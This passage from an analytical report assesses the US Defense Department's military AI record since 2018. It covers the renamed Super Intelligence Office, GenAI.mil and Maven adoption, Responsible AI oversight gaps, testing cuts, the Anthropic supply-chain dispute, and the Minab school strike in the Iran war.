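The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg wanted a single chain of command for developing and deploying AI, and clearer responsibility for funding the department's main AI platforms. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up DoD's transformation into an "AI-first enterprise". A defense official told DefenseScoop that the change would not add layers of review.

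The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". General Shanahan, by then retired, said that moving an office away from the secretary or deputy secretary signaled to the armed forces, whatever the intention, that "This isn't a priority." The Defense Innovation Unit had also once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". In the NDAA for fiscal 2024, Congress ordered the unit to report directly to the secretary of defense. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since put it back under the under secretary's direction, along with the CDAO and DARPA, as part of an overhaul described in the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*.

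The CDAO had already been losing senior leaders and technical staff since the start of the second Trump administration, MeriTalk reported, so the move cannot explain all of its difficulties. Shanahan's fear also seems too strong, because use of the Maven Smart System, the AI command software the CDAO oversaw, grew quickly in 2026. But that growth owed much to an order from the Pentagon's leadership. It shows that AI could still get the leadership's attention, but is weaker evidence of whether the CDAO could get results without it.

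### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. On 13 November DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programs and contracts continued.

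The new name did not alter existing AI regulations or mark a technical advance. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, pointed out that researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would surpass human abilities.

Earlier versions of the office's website had listed a range of officials and their positions, but by late November the redesigned site listed only Stanley and Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System and did not provide an updated account of how the office was organized. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's program director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Savan Kong, a former DoD official, thought reorganizing was normal but said that the leadership of a program like Maven "isn't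 a minor detail", because companies, Congress and the troops who depend on the software need to know who is accountable for it. A former military official warned that secrecy raised the risk of misuse.

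## Military use of AI since 2019, measured against the strategy

### Two later strategies

DoD has rewritten its expectations for AI twice since 2018. In November 2023, the CDAO issued a data, analytics and AI strategy that superseded both the 2018 strategy and a 2020 data strategy, according to GAO. The CDAO wanted to improve data first, and it let the services and agencies carry out the plan based on their own assessments of their readiness.

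Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy was far more urgent than the 2018 one. Hegseth wanted DoD on a wartime footing and called for an "AI first" force in every part of the department. GAO reported that he set new timelines for developing AI and told DoD to use metrics that assess how new AI affects military missions. At least on paper, these orders addressed two faults in the 2018 strategy: its weak measures of progress, which RAND and GAO had both criticized, and the lack of deadlines in its public summary.

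Hegseth also added a meaning to Responsible AI, DoD's name for its approach to making AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. The term had mainly concerned the care that DoD itself would take. Since January 2026 it has also meant using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", so the companies that make the models should not restrict lawful military uses.

The newer strategies make the 2018 one harder to judge. If AI use grew in 2026 because Hegseth demanded it, DoD was right in 2018 to predict that AI would spread through the department, but the growth is weak evidence that the 2018 plan worked.

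### Two inventories that cannot be compared

In April 2021 the JAIC gave Congress a baseline inventory of DoD's AI work, listing 685 project and budget-line accounts that included some AI. Only 135 of these had appeared in the president's information technology budget for fiscal 2021, according to GAO. The rules for that budget exempt software built into weapons, which probably explains part of the gap.

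The inventory left out all classified work. It also left out anything paid for from operations and maintenance funds, which cover the military's day-to-day costs. The JAIC had compiled its list from budget documents, and those for these activities were not yet fully machine-readable. JAIC officials could not estimate how many activities they had missed. They could not add up the spending either, because AI has no line of its own in the budget.

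CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026. A use case is a specific use of AI, such as recognizing targets automatically. The officials were still collecting information and thought the total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Other federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI use cases, but DoD is exempt, GAO noted in a review of generative AI.

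The two figures cannot show whether DoD's use of AI grew or declined, despite the drop of almost half, because the JAIC counted budget accounts and the CDAO counted ways of using AI. One account can pay for several AI systems, and a research project can have an account for years before anyone uses the result. A single commercial chatbot might have hundreds of uses and no account that mentions AI. Neither figure measures how heavily people use the systems.

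### GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System

In December 2025, DoD opened GenAI.mil, a portal where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for office work and other tasks. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force adopted it as their preferred system.

In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million of DoD's 3 million personnel had used the GenAI.mil portal, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI almost every day. The department had only about 80,000 generative AI users when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). Many of them relied on models that DoD laboratories had built.

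The exact numbers are doubtful. That same week, an official said the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, which is more people than Mazol said had ever used it. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that adoption was still under 50 percent in June. But even Mazol's figure is far more than the 100 users the Joint Common Foundation had in July 2021. RAND seems to have been roughly right in expecting AI to be in wide use for office work by about 2024, though much of the growth came from a kind of chatbot that did not exist when it made the forecast.

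The Maven Smart System has far fewer users, but it is closer to what DoD meant in 2018 by helping commanders make decisions. The system, built by the US software company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data from many separate systems and greatly speeds up target selection. Mazol said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March that year, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, with a formal place in DoD's plans and budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

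Maven has since spread further. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The project began with drone video in 2017 and is now in routine use across the military, which makes it the clearest case of what DoD calls scaling.

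Project Maven fits less well with DoD's expectation that the most transformative uses would come from experiments at the forward edge. One deputy secretary started it with a memorandum, and another's order helped it spread. But users did influence it. Cameron Stanley, DoD's AI chief, said that troops take the process they are given and "reconstruct" it to improve it. By April 2026, DoD personnel had also used GenAI.mil to make 100,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for them. These are the kind of local experiments DoD wanted, but the number alone does not show whether any of the agents are important.

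Progress has been slower in logistics, where Bryson Bort had expected some of the first successes. In September 2026 Stanley said DoD was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but did not connect its supply chains, from the factory to the field, well enough to prepare for a war lasting months.

### The AI workforce

DoD promised in 2018 to train and recruit people who understood AI. In December 2023, GAO found that DoD could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. DoD had written descriptions of AI roles and identified some occupations that involve AI, such as computer scientist. But it had not made anyone responsible for entering the roles in its personnel databases, so it could not count the people who filled them.

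GAO made three recommendations, and DoD partly agreed with them. DoD later planned to enter the AI roles in its databases by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by March 2027, but said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had not fully carried out any of the recommendations. DoD therefore cannot compare its current AI workforce with the one it had in 2018, which makes its prediction of "thousands of new AI experts" even harder to check.

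### From ethical principles to Responsible AI

DoD quickly kept its most specific promise on ethics. In February 2020, a year after it released the summary, it adopted five principles based on recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, which had consulted experts and the public for 15 months. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* linked them directly to the 2018 strategy. They apply both in and out of combat:

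- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data.
- Reliable: each system has clearly defined uses, and DoD tests its safety and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: DoD can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off.

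Putting the principles into practice took much longer. In May 2021 DoD set up a Responsible AI Working Council to help its organizations coordinate, and in 2022 it issued a plan with 64 tasks. As of April 2026, 29 were unfinished, according to an EconoTimes report on GAO's October 2026 review.

The office responsible for the program was also understaffed. In 2023 DoD authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganized.

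The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. That work was relevant to safety, but officials in four parts of DoD told GAO that during those months they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight and struggled to find out what other organizations were doing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has met since, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

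GAO also surveyed ten DoD organizations in the summer of 2025 about one AI use case each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so, but four said that no requirements for their system matched DoD's Responsible AI tenets, the six headings under which DoD puts its principles into practice. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use. The Air Force complained that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models, which makes it hard to meet the principle of traceability. The survey shows that some projects went ahead without the safeguards DoD had promised, though GAO acknowledged that ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

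DoD agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staff shortage, but GAO's published account of the recommendations has no completion date. In a separate evaluation, DoD's inspector general found that the CDAO still had to act on its AI strategy and policy to ensure effective governance. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2019 that DoD could replace its rules with weaker ones. DoD kept the principles but left much of the work of applying them undone.

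### Cuts to weapons testing

DoD had also promised in 2018 to pioneer new ways of testing AI. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of weapons in realistic conditions. The office had 94 staff, and he wanted to keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. DoD expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times (2025).

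Former senior officials warned that, with its testing office cut, DoD might get weapons into service faster but lose an independent check on them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop.

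The office tests all kinds of weapons, so the cuts are only indirect evidence about AI, but they are hard to reconcile with the 2018 promise. RAND had already found the existing methods inadequate for AI, and DoD has since put much more AI into use with fewer people to oversee its tests.

### Partnership and the Anthropic dispute

Google, which left Project Maven in 2018, now supplies its Gemini models to DoD through GenAI.mil, which is one important improvement in DoD's relations with AI companies. DoD added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the platform in August 2026.

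The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows the limits of its partnership with AI companies. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, however, a California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked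 the full appeals court to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny reported.

The two sides disagree about who should set the limits on military AI. In 2018 DoD hoped a public commitment to ethics would attract companies. Under the 2026 strategy, a company's ethical limits can be a reason for DoD not to buy its models.

### The Iran war and civilian harm

DoD also suggested in 2018 that AI could reduce civilian casualties. The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a major test. Harper reported that, according to Stanley, Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. This is strong evidence that the military can use AI on a large scale, but it does not show how many of the targets were the right ones.

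One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

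It is therefore not yet clear whether AI contributed to the deaths. Outdated intelligence can mislead analysts as easily as it can mislead software, so the strike might have happened without AI. But AI may have made the error more likely if people trusted its output too readily or if the pace of the strikes left them too little time to check it. In either case, having a person make the final decision is a weak safeguard if that person relies on the same bad information.

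Even a full account of Minab would not settle whether AI makes war safer for civilians overall. Settling that would require comparing civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without AI. DoD's claim is too modest for one disaster to refute, and the number of targets struck is not evidence for it.

### China, Russia and the American lead

The warning about rival powers has changed little since 2018. GAO opened its October 2026 review by stating that US adversaries and competitors "are investing heavily in AI", without naming a country or giving an amount. The statement agrees with DoD's claim that rivals were spending on military AI, but is not evidence for the more important claim that their spending threatened the American advantage.

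Confirming that the US lead was shrinking would require comparing military AI in the United States, China and Russia on at least two dates. The public American figures are inadequate for this because DoD's two inventories cannot be compared with each other. The numbers of people using GenAI.mil or Maven cannot fill the gap without similar figures for the Chinese and Russian armed forces. The war with Iran, a much weaker opponent, is also a poor guide to how American systems would perform against Chinese or Russian ones.

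DoD officials still treat the competition as urgent. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer, when asked about calls to slow AI development, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". But in September 2026, Mazol and Stanley both stressed that a shortage of computing power was an obstacle. DoD cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centers, so it has asked Congress to pay for secure, government-owned ones under the AI Arsenal program.
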